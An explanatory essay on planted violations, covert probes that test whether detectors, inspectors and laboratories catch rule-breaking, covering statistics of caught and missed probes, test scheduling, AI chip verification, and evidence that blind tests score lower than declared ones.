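# Planted violations: testing covertly whether enforcement still detects cheating

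## What a planted violation is and what it tests

A planted violation is a breach of the rules that an overseer stages, or has someone else stage, to test whether the people and machines responsible for catching such breaches do catch it. Airports, drug-testing laboratories, nuclear sites and banks have used the method for decades. At an airport, for example, an undercover employee carries a dummy bomb to the checkpoint. Practitioners also call a planted violation a covert test or a probe. The probe tests the detector, which includes the instruments and software, the staff, and the procedures the staff follow. Overseers need probes because a detector that reports no breaches may have stopped working, or there may be no breaches to report.

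### Two years without an alarm

Imagine two regulators, one in the north of a country and one in the south, who each supervise a hundred warehouses. No crate may leave a warehouse without a permit. Sensors at the gates read a tag on every crate and ring an alarm when a crate without a permit goes through. At the end of the year, the two regulators' logs are identical and show no alarms. The northern warehouse owners obeyed the rule, while in the south a contractor disconnected the alarm line in February during another repair, and crates have left without permits every week since.

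Studying the southern log more closely would not help, and the reason is arithmetical. Feinstein (1991), in *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection*, set it out for US tax audits: when an audit finds nothing, either the taxpayer did not evade, or he did and the examiner missed it. Write *e* for the chance that a licensee breaks the rule during the year, and *d* for the detection probability, the chance that the detector catches a breach of a given kind. (The miss rate is 1 − *d*.) The chance of a clean record is then

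(1 − *e*) + *e*(1 − *d*) = 1 − *ed*.

The result depends only on the product of *e* and *d*. Because *e* is zero in the north and *d* is zero in the south, ten more years of logs would not help either regulator tell which situation it is in. A record with a few alarms has the same problem. If one licensee in a hundred cheats and the detector is perfect, the regulator sees as many alarms, on average, as if two in a hundred cheat and the detector misses half of them.

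A planted violation removes one of the two unknowns. The overseer knows the breach took place because she arranged it, so *e* is 1 and the chance of a clean record falls to 1 − *d*. If each regulator has a colleague drive a crate through a gate without a permit, the northern alarm rings and the southern one does not. Even a working detector sometimes misses a violation, so a careful regulator would send more than one crate.

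Feinstein had no staged tax returns, so he inferred *d* from differences between examiners. If some examiners find much more evasion than others in comparable returns, the others are presumably missing it. He estimated that the average examiner detected about 50 per cent of the evasion in both years he studied, 1982 and 1985. Differences in detection rates explained at least as much of the variation in detected evasion as differences between taxpayers did. He asked readers to treat the 50 per cent with caution, since a statistician cannot always separate cheating from detection in data of this kind. *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Feinstein 1989) addressed the same problem in nuclear safety, using more than a thousand inspections to model both the violations and the inspectors' unequal success in finding them. A probe measures *d* directly, but only for the kind of breach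 that the overseer chose to stage.

### A dead detector that kept ringing

A detector that doesn't work can also raise many alarms. The British manufacturer of the GT200, a hand-held device with a swivelling antenna, claimed it could find drugs and explosives from as far as 5 km away. The Mexican government bought more than 940 of them, and press releases credited the device with hundreds of successful searches. Mochán and Ramírez-Solís (2013), in *Effectiveness of the GT200 Molecular Detector*, describe the test they ran in October 2011, after a judge ordered the army to take part.

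A soldier placed eight cardboard boxes at spots he chose in an abandoned ballroom and put more than 1,600 capsules of an amphetamine-type drug and four bullets into one of them. In the first four trials, the operator of the GT200 detector watched him do it, and the antenna pointed to the right box every time. The chance of guessing correctly four times in a row is about 1 in 4,000. In the next 20 trials, the operator left the room while coin tosses determined which box held the sample. He and a colleague, who took turns with the device, found it 3 times. Guessing would find it 2.5 times on average, and a device that found the sample half the time would score exactly three hits in only about one in a thousand such series.

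The hundreds of reported successes could not have revealed any of this. When a real search turns up nothing, nobody knows whether there was something to find, so misses go unrecorded. As for the hits, Mochán and Ramírez-Solís concluded that the user steers the antenna towards where he expects the sample to be, perhaps unknowingly. A soldier with good hunches would therefore have had good results without a working detector.

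In Thailand a government study produced much the same result. According to Human Rights Watch's *Thailand Stop Using Discredited Explosives Detector* (2010), the GT200 found explosives in 20 per cent of cases, where guessing would have found them in 25. Thai soldiers treated its readings as grounds for detention, and civil-rights lawyers said that about one in ten arrests of suspected insurgents since 2007 resulted from such a reading. Probes alone do not measure how often a detector raises false alarms, which are alarms when no breach has occurred, real or planted. A detector that sounded all the time would catch every probe. An overseer therefore has to count the alarms that innocent cases set off as well as the probes that the detector catches.

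The soldiers in the ballroom knew they were being tested, which makes it a declared test, and they signed a statement that the conditions suited the device. In a blind test, the tested party takes the probe for ordinary work. (Mochán and Ramírez-Solís call their experiment "double-blind" in the laboratory sense, meaning that neither the searcher nor the experimenter at his side knew which box held the sample.) An operator who knows the answer can give it without any detector. Hiding the answer prevents this, but an operator who knows he is being tested may still try harder than usual, which is why some laboratories receive disguised samples among their routine work.

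### From the breach to the response

Several steps separate a breach from its consequences, and a detector can fail at any of them. In *Intrusion Detection Systems and Subsystems*, a manual for sites licensed by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Bowen, Sohinki and Potter (2017) divide detection into sensing, communication of the alarm and assessment by a person, followed by the response. They write, "Detection without assessment is not considered detection."

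Take a probe at such a site. One night an employee, with the regulator's permission, crawls across the strip between the two perimeter fences.

- The breach has to leave a trace. His body should disturb the microwave field that covers the strip, but uneven ground can leave patches that the field does not reach.
- The trace has to raise an alarm. The disturbance must exceed a threshold, and the signal must arrive on a screen in the alarm room. Somebody may have set the threshold too high after a season of alarms from rainstorms.
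- Someone has to judge the alarm. Animals the size of a rabbit also set off microwave sensors. A guard who has seen forty rabbits this month glances at a dark camera picture and decides that this is the forty-first.
- Someone has to act. A guard who believes the alarm must still send a patrol, and the patrol must go to the right place.

The chance that the whole chain works is the product of the chances that each step works, given that the earlier ones did. If each of the four steps works 95 times in 100, the detector as a whole catches about 81 breaches in 100. So a manufacturer can truthfully claim 95 per cent for a sensor even though the site that installed it catches noticeably fewer than 95 breaches in 100. An overseer who stops the probe as soon as the alarm sounds has measured only half of the chain.

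When a planted violation is missed, the miss alone does not show which step of enforcement failed. GAO's *Transportation Security* (2008), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, found that inspectors who ran covert tests at American airports did not systematically record the causes of failures. Screening equipment might fail to detect the item, officers might not follow the procedure, or the procedure might be too vague to help them. The inspectors' officials left out equipment failures because the dummy item might have been badly designed. This is a fair concern, since a staged breach may lack the trace that a real one would leave, and then even a working detector would miss it. Better records would help. An overseer who logs whether the trace appeared, when the alarm sounded, what the guard concluded and what he then did gets four results from each probe, and can check a suspect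 dummy afterwards.

### What resembles a planted violation

An inspection looks for real breaches. The overseer learns something about the licensee if it finds one, but if it finds none, she again has only 1 − *ed* to go on. Inspections and probes work well together because knowing *d* from the probes lets her draw some conclusion from a clean inspection record.

A calibration tests an instrument on its own. Bowen and colleagues describe such a check for microwave sensors, in which a tester slowly drags a 30-centimetre-wide aluminium ball through the sensor's field in place of a small crawling adult. The ball presents the same target from every side, and pulling it is less tiring than crawling, so the results are more repeatable than those with people, which helps when setting up a sensor. However, the check does not test whether a guard would mistake a crawling man for a rabbit.

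In vulnerability research, the researcher attacks a detector in the hope of finding a flaw that nobody knew about, and one success is enough to make the work worthwhile. A planted violation usually repeats a breach that the overseer already understands, and it is useful because the overseer can compare how many are caught with how many are missed. After engineers repair a flaw that a researcher found, the old attack is a good way to test whether the repair still works a year later.

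In a planted violation, someone working for the overseer commits the breach, and there is no suspect. In a sting, by contrast, an official offers a suspect the chance to break a rule and has evidence against him if he takes it. Outsiders, and sometimes the staff, still tend to see a planted violation as a sting aimed at the guard. The US Transportation Security Administration, which screens air passengers, said on its page *Covert Testing* that its tests were meant to uncover weaknesses in training, procedures or technology, although many people thought they were meant to catch an officer missing an object. The distinction is less clear in practice, because the agency required officers who failed a test to take remedial training, as GAO notes.

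An undercover purchase can be both a sting and a planted violation. Suppose an auditor invents an unlicensed company and uses its name to order a restricted chemical from a dealer. The law requires the dealer to refuse unlicensed buyers and to report every sale, and the regulator has to pick out improper sales from the reports. If the dealer sells, he commits a real breach, and the purchase is a sting on him. The sale is also a planted violation for the regulator, because the auditor knows it happened and can see whether anyone at the regulator notices the report.

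If the dealer refuses to sell, the probe never reaches the regulator, so the auditor should count it as neither a catch nor a miss by the regulator. She could count the refusal as a catch only if she had defined the detector to include dealers, which is defensible because the law requires them to check buyers. The auditor has to decide whose performance she is testing before the purchase, because afterwards she will be tempted to choose whichever definition makes the result look best.

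### Governed chips and their reports

Proposals to govern AI chips would often put the overseer in the same position as the two regulators with clean logs. An AI chip is a processor built to do the enormous amount of arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a supply chain that depends on a handful of firms, with Nvidia prominent in design and TSMC in fabrication. The buyers include cloud companies and AI developers, who may connect more than 100,000 chips to train a single system.

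A governed chip is one whose owner must report its identity, location or use to a verifier, which may be the chip maker or a regulator. The verifier receives and checks these reports but seldom sees the chip after the sale. Most of what it knows comes from messages sent by a device held by the party that would gain from cheating. Three kinds of report matter most.

Attestation is a cryptographically signed statement in which a chip identifies itself and the software it runs. In a typical scheme, the manufacturer places a secret key inside each chip and keeps a matching public key. The verifier sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip returns that number with a digital fingerprint of its software, and signs both with the secret key. The verifier uses the public key to confirm which chip signed and the random number to confirm that the answer is new. If something is wrong, the verifier's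 records should show a signature that fails the check, a fingerprint that matches no approved software, or no answer.

Metering means recording how much computation a chip has done, so that the verifier can compare use with a limit or a declaration. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second performs about 2.6 × 10²¹ in thirty days, and ten thousand of them perform 2.6 × 10²⁵. If the owner declared only 10²⁵ operations for the month, the comparison should raise an alarm. The count can come from inside the chip or from indirect evidence such as billing records and electricity use. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, classes metering on the chip as still in need of research. Indirect evidence is available now, but it has the silent-detector problem. Classifiers that use power draw, network traffic and similar signals have recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy,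 but only on workloads that nobody had disguised. Ansari points out that nobody has systematically tested them on disguised workloads.

Location verification checks where a chip is. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), finds that methods that measure delay are the most promising. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, or about 200 km in glass fibre. A reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds therefore proves that the chip is at most 1,500 km away, and it is probably within 1,000 km. A slow reply proves much less, because a busy network also causes delay. Without the signature, the verifier would learn only that some machine is nearby.

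Detection takes the same steps here as at the fence. If a chip registered in one country has moved to another, a run of its replies will be too slow for the registered address, and some replies to a server elsewhere may be surprisingly quick. Software has to flag the pattern, an analyst has to decide that congestion isn't the cause, and somebody has to question the owner or send an inspector. A year of reports showing no violations would look the same whether every owner had complied or somebody had switched off the flag during the year.

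Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to be tamper-evident but need not be tamper-proof, by analogy with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors verify what states declare about their nuclear material. A verifier that adopts this standard accepts that some owners can tamper with their chips and relies on noticing when they do. To test whether it would notice, the verifier could have a cooperating owner move a registered chip, then check whether an analyst ever sees the resulting slow replies.

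## What a count of caught and missed probes proves

Suppose the northern regulator sends 30 crates without permits through her gates during the year, and the alarm rings for every one. She cannot conclude that her detector never misses. A detector that misses one crate in 50 would still catch 30 in a row more often than not. One that misses a crate in five would catch all 30 only about once in 800 tries, so she can rule that out. The highest miss rate she still has to take seriously is somewhere between those two.

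### A clean record

Write *m* for the miss rate. Suppose also that the probes are independent, meaning that once *m* is known, the result of one probe gives no hint about the result of another. The chance that the detector catches all *n* probes is then (1 − *m*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of *m* that would make such a clean record rarer than 1 in 20. Setting (1 − *m*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving gives the limit:

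*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

A regulator who catches all 30 of her probes can state with 95 per cent confidence that her miss rate is below 9.5 per cent. She would need 59 catches without a miss to lower that limit to 5 per cent, and 299 to lower it to 1 per cent.

A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answer. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *m* the logarithm of 1 − *m* is close to −*m*, so the limit is about 3/*n*, or 10 per cent for 30 probes. Halving the limit therefore takes twice as many probes.

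An overseer can choose a confidence level other than 95 per cent. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derived the same limit for any level of confidence and applied it to cisplatin, a cancer drug that permanently damages the hearing of up to 31 per cent of patients at a common dose. If seven patients receive a protective treatment with the drug and none of them loses hearing, the doctors can be 90 per cent confident that the rate is now below 31 per cent. That justifies a larger trial, but Carter and Woolson warn against inferring from so few patients that a treatment is harmless. An overseer who wants a first look at a detector with only a few probes can likewise accept 90 per cent, which changes the 3 in the rule to 2.3. If she plans to cut back inspections because of the result, she might ask for 99 per cent, which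 changes the 3 to 4.6.

The limit is an upper bound on the miss rate, though people often misread it as an estimate. Five clean probes give a limit of 45 per cent, but the detector may miss fewer than 45 breaches in 100. Drug regulators run into this problem when they use the rule of three to assign a frequency to side effects that nobody saw in the trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the assigned frequency can then be higher than the true one. The 95 per cent confidence means that an overseer who applied the method to many detectors would get a limit that is too low for at most one in 20 of them. It doesn't mean there is a 95 per cent probability that this detector's miss rate is below the limit.

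Small tests are weak evidence against rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates how weak for collections of prompts designed to draw harmful answers from AI models. If a model answers harmfully once in 1,000 times, a collection of 313 prompts will draw no harmful answers 73 per cent of the time. To bring that chance below 5 per cent, a tester needs more than 2,995 prompts, but the largest of the eight collections in the review had 2,100.

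The formula also bounds the rate of false alarms if the overseer counts innocent cases instead of probes. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) gives the example of software that looks for AI-written text, whose developer needs 2,995 human-written documents with no false alerts to show that the rate is below 0.1 per cent. An overseer should run both counts at the same alarm setting, because someone who knows that a single miss means failure can lower the threshold until every probe sets off the alarm. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) accounts for developers who have calibrated their systems to pass such a test.

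### Mixed results

Most detectors miss some probes. For these cases Clopper and Pearson published an exact method in 1934, which extends the reasoning above. With *x* misses in *n* probes, the limit is the miss rate at which *x* or fewer misses would occur only 5 per cent of the time. For one miss, the overseer solves

(1 − *m*)ⁿ + *nm*(1 − *m*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05,

where the first term is the chance of no misses and the second the chance of exactly one. In practice she would use a spreadsheet. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) gives the form that spreadsheets need: if the detector catches *k* of *n* probes, the lower limit on its detection probability is the 5 per cent point of the beta distribution with parameters *k* and *n* − *k* + 1. (The beta distribution is a family of curves over the range from 0 to 1, and the two parameters set the shape.)

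| Probes | Limit on the miss rate, all caught | Rule of three | Limit on the miss rate, one missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 39.4% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 14.9% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 5.1% | 7.8% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.6% |

An overseer who wants a limit of 5 per cent and is willing to tolerate one miss must plan 93 probes, instead of the 59 that are enough when none is missed.

She also has to choose her plan before the first probe. Suppose she plans 59 probes, sees one miss, and then continues to 93 because that plan would have allowed one miss. She has given the detector two chances to pass. A detector with a true miss rate of exactly 5 per cent would pass this improvised test about 7.5 per cent of the time, compared with at most 5 per cent under either plan alone. Discarding a miss afterwards because the dummy looked unconvincing makes the test even less reliable, unless she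 examines the dummies from the caught probes just as strictly.

For a range with both a lower and an upper end, the overseer allows a 2.5 per cent chance of error on each side. If a detector catches 40 of 50 probes, the range for its detection probability is 66 to 90 per cent, which is wide given the work of running 50 probes. But a few dozen probes are enough to show that a detector performs very badly. If it misses 67 of 70 probes, as screeners at American airports did, the upper end of the range is only about 12 per cent.

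### Adding what the overseer already believes

The limits so far use only the count. A Bayesian calculation also uses a prior, a stated belief about the miss rate before the test, and updates it with the results. A common prior in engineering is the uniform prior, which treats every miss rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses it for the chance that a detection fails. After *x* misses in *n* probes, the updated belief is a beta distribution with parameters *x* + 1 and *n* − *x* + 1 and mean (*x* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For the 30 caught crates, the mean is 1/32, or about 3 per cent. If the regulator accepts the prior, she can now say that there is a 95 per cent probability that the miss rate is below 9.2 per cent.

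Someone else may start from a different belief. *Bayesian Statistics* (2024), a review for reliability engineers, describes a beta prior as counting as much as a certain number of earlier trials. An auditor who remembers that the gates caught 7 of 10 crates last year, and thinks that little has changed, could begin with those ten trials. After the 30 catches, he expects the gates to miss 3 in 40, or 7.5 per cent, more than twice the regulator's figure. Stating the priors shows that the two disagree about how relevant last year's test is.

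The shape of the prior matters most for software, which may work perfectly for a given kind of breach or fail in a way nobody has noticed. Suppose the regulator considers these two possibilities equally likely and, if the software does fail, treats every miss rate as equally likely. After 30 catches she will be 97 per cent sure that it is perfect, and her expected miss rate will be about 0.1 per cent. If the software then misses the 31st probe, it cannot be perfect, and the expected miss rate jumps to 6 per cent. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) finds the same pattern under much weaker assumptions about the prior. Even the most cautious forecast of trouble-free operation rises towards certainty as successes accumulate, but after any failure it levels off at a lower value. So a regulator who intends to rely on the forecast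 from an unbroken run of catches has to say in advance how she will treat a miss.

### Estimating the real breaches that escaped

An overseer can also use planted breaches to estimate how many real ones went undetected. In software testing this method is called error seeding, and it is usually credited to Harlan Mills, who described it at IBM in 1972. Someone adds known errors to a program without telling the testers where they are. *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, lecture notes by Cameron (2013), gives an example in which the testers find 73 of 100 seeded errors and 219 real ones. They have presumably found 73 per cent of the real errors too, so the program originally contained about 300 real errors, of which 81 remain.

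Biologists count animals in much the same way, using a method called capture-recapture. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, they catch some, mark them and put them back. If a fifth of the fish in a later catch carry marks, the marked fish are probably about a fifth of all the fish in the lake. The planted breaches correspond to the marked fish.

Take a regulator who plants 50 breaches in a year. Her detector catches 40 of them, along with 12 real breaches. The detection probability is about 40/50, or 80 per cent, and if it is the same for real breaches, the total number of real breaches was about

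12 ÷ 0.8 = 15.

On this estimate, three real breaches escaped. The fish formula gives the same result. She planted 50 breaches, and 40 of the 52 she caught were planted, so there were 50 × 52/40 = 65 in total, 15 of them real. The range of 66 to 90 per cent for the detection probability would by itself put the number of real breaches between 13 and 18, and luck in which of them were caught widens the range further.

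The calculation assumes equal catchability, meaning that the detector is as likely to catch a real breach as a planted one. If it is only half as likely to catch a real breach, the detection probability for real breaches is 40 per cent, the estimated total is 12 ÷ 0.4 = 30, and the number that escaped rises from 3 to 18. The regulator can't tell from her figures which case applies, because 40 catches out of 50 probes and 12 real finds are compatible with both.

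The assumption matters just as much when the detector finds no real breaches. If the detection probability is 80 per cent, two real breaches would both escape only 4 times in 100, so a regulator who found none could be fairly sure there was at most one. If it is 40 per cent, she could not rule out five.

Software researchers have tested whether seeded errors are about as hard to find as original ones. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* describes an experiment with 17 Pascal programs that different people had written to do the same job. The experimenters made 408 versions, each with one seeded error, and measured how long each error took to cause a failure. Some seeded errors were very hard to find, as were some original ones, which supports the idea that the two groups are about equally difficult overall. However, difficulty varied widely among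 errors of the same type. Seeded errors also occasionally corrected original ones, so the two kinds interfered with each other. In *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, Andrews compared machine-made errors with known faults in several programs and judged, on the data available so far, that the machine-made ones give trustworthy results.

These results are encouraging for software, but a cheat, unlike a programming mistake, tries to avoid detection and may know where the detector is weak. So the natural guess is that real breaches are harder to catch than planted ones, and that 15 is too low.

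The regulator can check the guess if she learns of real breaches in another way. Suppose informants report ten, and she finds from her records that the detector had already caught four of them. That suggests a detection probability of 40 per cent, although with so few cases the exact range runs from 12 to 74 per cent. She would also have to consider whether the breaches informants notice are typical. Even so, she could learn something about real cheats from a handful of such cases that she could not learn from another fifty probes.

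### How often to test

A good result in January does not rule out a failure in February, when a contractor might disconnect the alarm line. Engineers who maintain emergency valves and fire detectors face the same problem, because this equipment can fail without anyone noticing and stay broken until someone needs it or tests it.

Let silent failures occur at a constant rate λ, and let someone test the detector at regular intervals of length *T*. Just after a successful test, the detector is working. The chance that it has failed by a time *t* after the test is 1 − e^(−λ*t*), or about λ*t* when λ*t* is small. This chance climbs in a nearly straight line from zero to λ*T* and drops back to zero after the next test and any repair. Its average is therefore about

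λ*T*/2,

which is also the fraction of time for which the detector is dead without anyone knowing. Lundteigen (2026), in *Reliability and Safety Analysis*, a course text at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), gives the derivation and notes that λ*T* is usually well below 0.1 in industry. A typical safety device there fails silently about once in a hundred years.

A detector that depends on contractors and software settings could easily fail more often. If it fails silently once every two years, λ is 0.5 per year. Quarterly tests then leave the detector dead and unnoticed for about 6 per cent of the time, or three weeks a year, and monthly tests for about 2 per cent. For yearly tests the exact average is 21 per cent. The shortcut gives 25 per cent because λ*T* is now too large for it to be accurate.

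How many probes to send and how often to send them are therefore separate decisions. Twelve probes sent on one day, all caught, put an upper limit of 22 per cent on that day's miss rate but cannot reveal a failure the following week. Sending one probe a month gives the same limit after a year if all are caught and the detector stays the same. It also reveals most silent failures within weeks.

When a test finds a dead detector, the overseer has to decide which of her old records to distrust. A result in Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD* implies that, for a single device, the failure began on average halfway through the interval between tests. But it could have begun the day after the last successful test, so she should recheck everything back to that date.

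The formula assumes that each test reveals any failure and that someone then repairs the detector at once. But one missed probe does not prove that the detector has failed, since a working detector also misses some. Suppose a working detector catches 90 per cent of probes, fails once every two years on average, and is tested quarterly. The chance that it has failed since the last test is about 12 per cent. A miss raises this to 57 per cent and a second miss to 93 per cent, so the overseer should repeat a missed probe promptly. If each repair takes a month, the detector is out of action for a further 4 per cent of the time, but the overseer knows about these outages and can post extra guards.

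Some failures never show up in tests. Slides from NTNU (2007) call them test-independent failures and explain that a test can differ from a real emergency for many good reasons. Brissaud and Oliveira (2015), in *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand*, modelled safety systems over eight years and assumed that periodic tests could reveal 90 per cent of hidden failures in some cases and 70 per cent in others. The rest accumulate because nobody finds and repairs them. If a tenth of the silent failures at the warehouse gates are of this kind and nobody finds them for eight years, the detector will be dead for about 22 per cent of that time under quarterly testing, compared with the 6 per cent given by the simple formula. Monthly testing would reduce this only to 19 per cent, so the overseer would gain much more by adding a different kind of probe.

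A test can also break the detector. Lecture material from MIT OpenCourseWare lists defects that tests introduce and equipment that staff fail to reconnect properly afterwards. If a guard silences the alarm line for a planned probe and forgets to switch it back on, the guard has created the failure that the probe was supposed to find, and it will last until the next probe.

### When fifty probes count as one

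All the sample sizes above assume independent trials. *CORE-RL* (2026), which applies the Clopper–Pearson method to AI systems that control machines, tries to make its trials independent by drawing a new starting state and new random disturbances for each one. An overseer rarely has such control and can easily count the same evidence several times.

*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports a test of 20 components in which there was nothing to find. None produced a false signal, which puts an upper limit of 13.9 per cent on the false-signal rate. Counting each component separately under each set of operating conditions gives 54 cases and lowers the limit to 5.4 per cent. Those cases still come from the same 20 components, and the paper rests its claim on the 13.9 per cent limit.

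Suppose the check is a program that behaves identically at every gate, comparing the tag on each crate with the same list of permits. If the regulator sends the same kind of crate through 50 gates, the program will catch all 50 or miss all 50. If it catches them all, the formula for a clean record gives an upper limit of 5.8 per cent on the miss rate, but the formula assumes 50 independent catches and she has made only one observation. That one observation is still enough to show that the miss rate for this kind of crate is 0, because the rate can only be 0 or 1. The formula gives a useless limit of 95 per cent for one probe because it allows for every miss rate between 0 and 1.

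The other 49 probes are still useful if the gates differ in ways the regulator hasn't noticed. One may run an old version of the program or have a loose cable. But she will usually learn more by trying different breaches, such as a missing tag or an expired permit. She might include some cases she expects to be difficult. If the detector catches those too, she should still be a little careful. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) observes that a test without failures may mean that the difficult cases were not difficult for the software.

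Testing human judgement takes many more probes, because guards differ and the same guard may be alert at ten in the morning and tired at four. How the overseer spreads the probes also matters. Suppose one guard in ten waves every crate through while the others catch every breach, so that the average miss rate is 10 per cent. If she picks three guards at random and tests each of them 20 times, the chance that all 60 probes are caught is 73 per cent. If she tests 60 guards once each, it is about 0.2 per cent. Both plans use 60 probes, but the first gives only three independent observations, because repeating the test on the same guard always gives the same result.

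Multiplying the miss rates of several layers of detection can also give the wrong answer when the layers share a cause of failure. If a gate sensor and a camera each miss 10 per cent of breaches, and their misses are unrelated, 1 per cent of breaches get past both. But if both devices depend on the same tag, a breach that defeats one may defeat the other, and up to 10 per cent could get through. In an example from Lundteigen and Rausand, a system of three sensors works as long as any two do. Only a tenth of each sensor's failures come from a cause that disables all three together, yet these account for about 87 per cent of the time that the system is out of action. To measure the miss rate of the whole arrangement, an overseer has to send probes through all the layers together and count how many go undetected.

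Many detectors combine software with human judgement, and the human step takes more probes to test. When a verifier has a registered chip moved, software should flag the slow replies, and an analyst then decides what they mean. A few probes of each kind can establish whether the flag appears, as long as the software and its settings stay the same. To learn how often analysts dismiss the flag as congestion, the verifier needs dozens of probes, spread over different analysts and weeks.

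## Whether the tested party knows it is a test

A guard who knows that a crate is a test can check it twice. If he catches all 30 such crates, the regulator learns how well he does when he checks twice. The argument for secrecy assumes that people take more care when they know they are being tested, and that this extra care makes a declared test overstate how well they perform on other days. If both are true, it seems that only a blind test measures everyday performance. The best evidence comes from laboratories, because a tester can send a laboratory the same sample twice, once marked as a test and once under a patient's name.

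### Drug laboratories in the 1970s and 1980s

Peterson and Gaensslen (2001) studied for the US Justice Department whether DNA laboratories should face blind tests. Their report, *Developing Criteria for Model External DNA Proficiency Testing*, reviews blind tests already tried in other kinds of laboratory. The oldest comparison they describe, by Lamotte and colleagues (1977), used trials from 1973 and 1975. Laboratories received one set of urine samples that they knew were tests, while hospital administrators and physicians sent them an identical set as ordinary patients' urine. Wherever the figures allowed a comparison, the laboratories found a larger share of the drugs in the set they knew was a test.

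Hansen, Caudill and Boone (1985), in JAMA, followed 13 laboratories from 1973 to 1981 and sent each 100 disguised samples a year. The laboratories gave fewer correct answers on these than on declared tests run by the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC), and they missed more drugs. Their results on the disguised samples did not improve significantly over the period, although the available methods did. The declared results start only in 1979, so this comparison is looser than that of Lamotte and colleagues, in which the two sets of samples arrived together.

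Other studies from the period measured the gap between blind and declared scores. Mason (1981) found that laboratories gave correct results for 36 to 60 per cent of the CDC's blind urine samples and for all of the declared ones. Boone and colleagues (1982) found blind scores 27 percentage points below the declared averages. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported accuracy of 90 to 95 per cent in one declared programme with about 350 laboratories, so perfect declared scores were not typical of the whole industry. Even so, a customer who relied on declared scores would have badly overestimated the accuracy of the service he was buying.

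These results are about forty years old, and the gap narrowed soon afterwards. In 1987 Frings, White and Battaglia tested laboratories on five drugs of abuse and found them 99.2 per cent accurate, with a miss rate of 0.8 per cent. Critics objected that the laboratories had known about the test, so the three researchers repeated it with disguised samples in 1989. Accuracy fell to 97 per cent, and the miss rate nearly tripled to 2.36 per cent. The researchers judged the two results comparable, which is true of accuracy, but an overseer who wants to know how many breaches go undetected would care more about the miss rate.

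### One specimen sent twice

The cleanest later comparison comes from HIV testing, where Schalla and colleagues (1996) split blood specimens and sent one part to a laboratory as a patient's sample (the blind part) and another to the same laboratory as a declared test. Laboratories made mistakes in 25 of the 6,967 pairs, on the blind part alone in 14, on the declared part alone in 9, and on both in 2. If knowing about the test made no difference, each of the 23 one-sided mistakes would be equally likely to fall on either part, and 14 or more would fall on the blind part about one time in five. The study is therefore compatible with no effect, and any effect it could have missed was tiny in absolute terms. The US Army had found much the same in 1988, when laboratories got 4 of 1,098 blind samples wrong and none of the declared ones.

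Averages can hide individual laboratories that do much worse when they don't know they are being tested. Reilly and colleagues (1996) tested how well 22 laboratories measured lead in blood, using samples from cows and goats that had been fed lead salts. Most laboratories did about equally well on declared and blind samples. But six scored above the pass mark of 80 per cent on the declared samples and below it on the blind ones, and two of them dropped by more than 35 points. An overseer with a hundred warehouses would want to find the ones that behave like these six laboratories, and declared tests alone would miss them.

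Peterson and Gaensslen conclude that blind and declared tests have often produced similar results since the late 1980s, presumably because technology and standards improved. They add that some studies were too small to detect a difference. Automation would explain part of the change. A machine that treats every sample identically won't perform better on a declared test, so secrecy should matter most where people make decisions, including decisions about how to use the machine.

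### What people do differently when they know

A declared test can overstate a laboratory's performance for reasons other than extra attention. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* describes the problem of a laboratory measuring the test sample several times and reporting the average, though it measures a customer's sample only once. If random error puts a single measurement outside the permitted range one time in 20, the average of four independent measurements falls outside it only about once in 11,000 times, because the average has half the spread. This assumes the usual bell-shaped errors. The same paper mentions laboratories that stop other work and recalibrate their instruments for a test, but this evidence is anecdotal.

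A laboratory may also use a better method on a declared test. Some of the researchers who found large gaps in drug testing suspected that laboratories had run a cheaper and less sensitive test on the disguised samples because the order didn't specify which test to use. If so, the staff weren't careless, and the remedy is to specify the test in the order rather than retrain them. Some laboratories cheated outright. Boone, Hearn and Lewis (1985) found evident collusion on declared tests among doctors' office laboratories in one small area.

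All of these raise the score on a declared test. Knowing about a test seems to have a less straightforward effect in firearms examination. An examiner compares the marks on bullets or cartridge cases under a microscope and reports that the same gun fired them (an identification), that different guns did (an elimination), or that he cannot tell (inconclusive). Scorers have often accepted "inconclusive" as correct, so an examiner who fears a mistake can give that answer with little risk of being marked wrong.

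The Houston Forensic Science Center, which examines evidence mainly for the city's police, has slipped staged cases into its casework since 2015. Its examiners recognised some of these as tests and took the others for real. *The Hawthorne effect in studies of firearm and toolmark examiners* (2025), by the psychologist Nicholas Scurich and colleagues from the centre, compares the results of the two groups of cases. (The Hawthorne effect is the tendency of people to behave differently when they know that someone is studying them.) According to Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026), examiners who recognised a test were 43.5 per cent more likely to call a comparison inconclusive.

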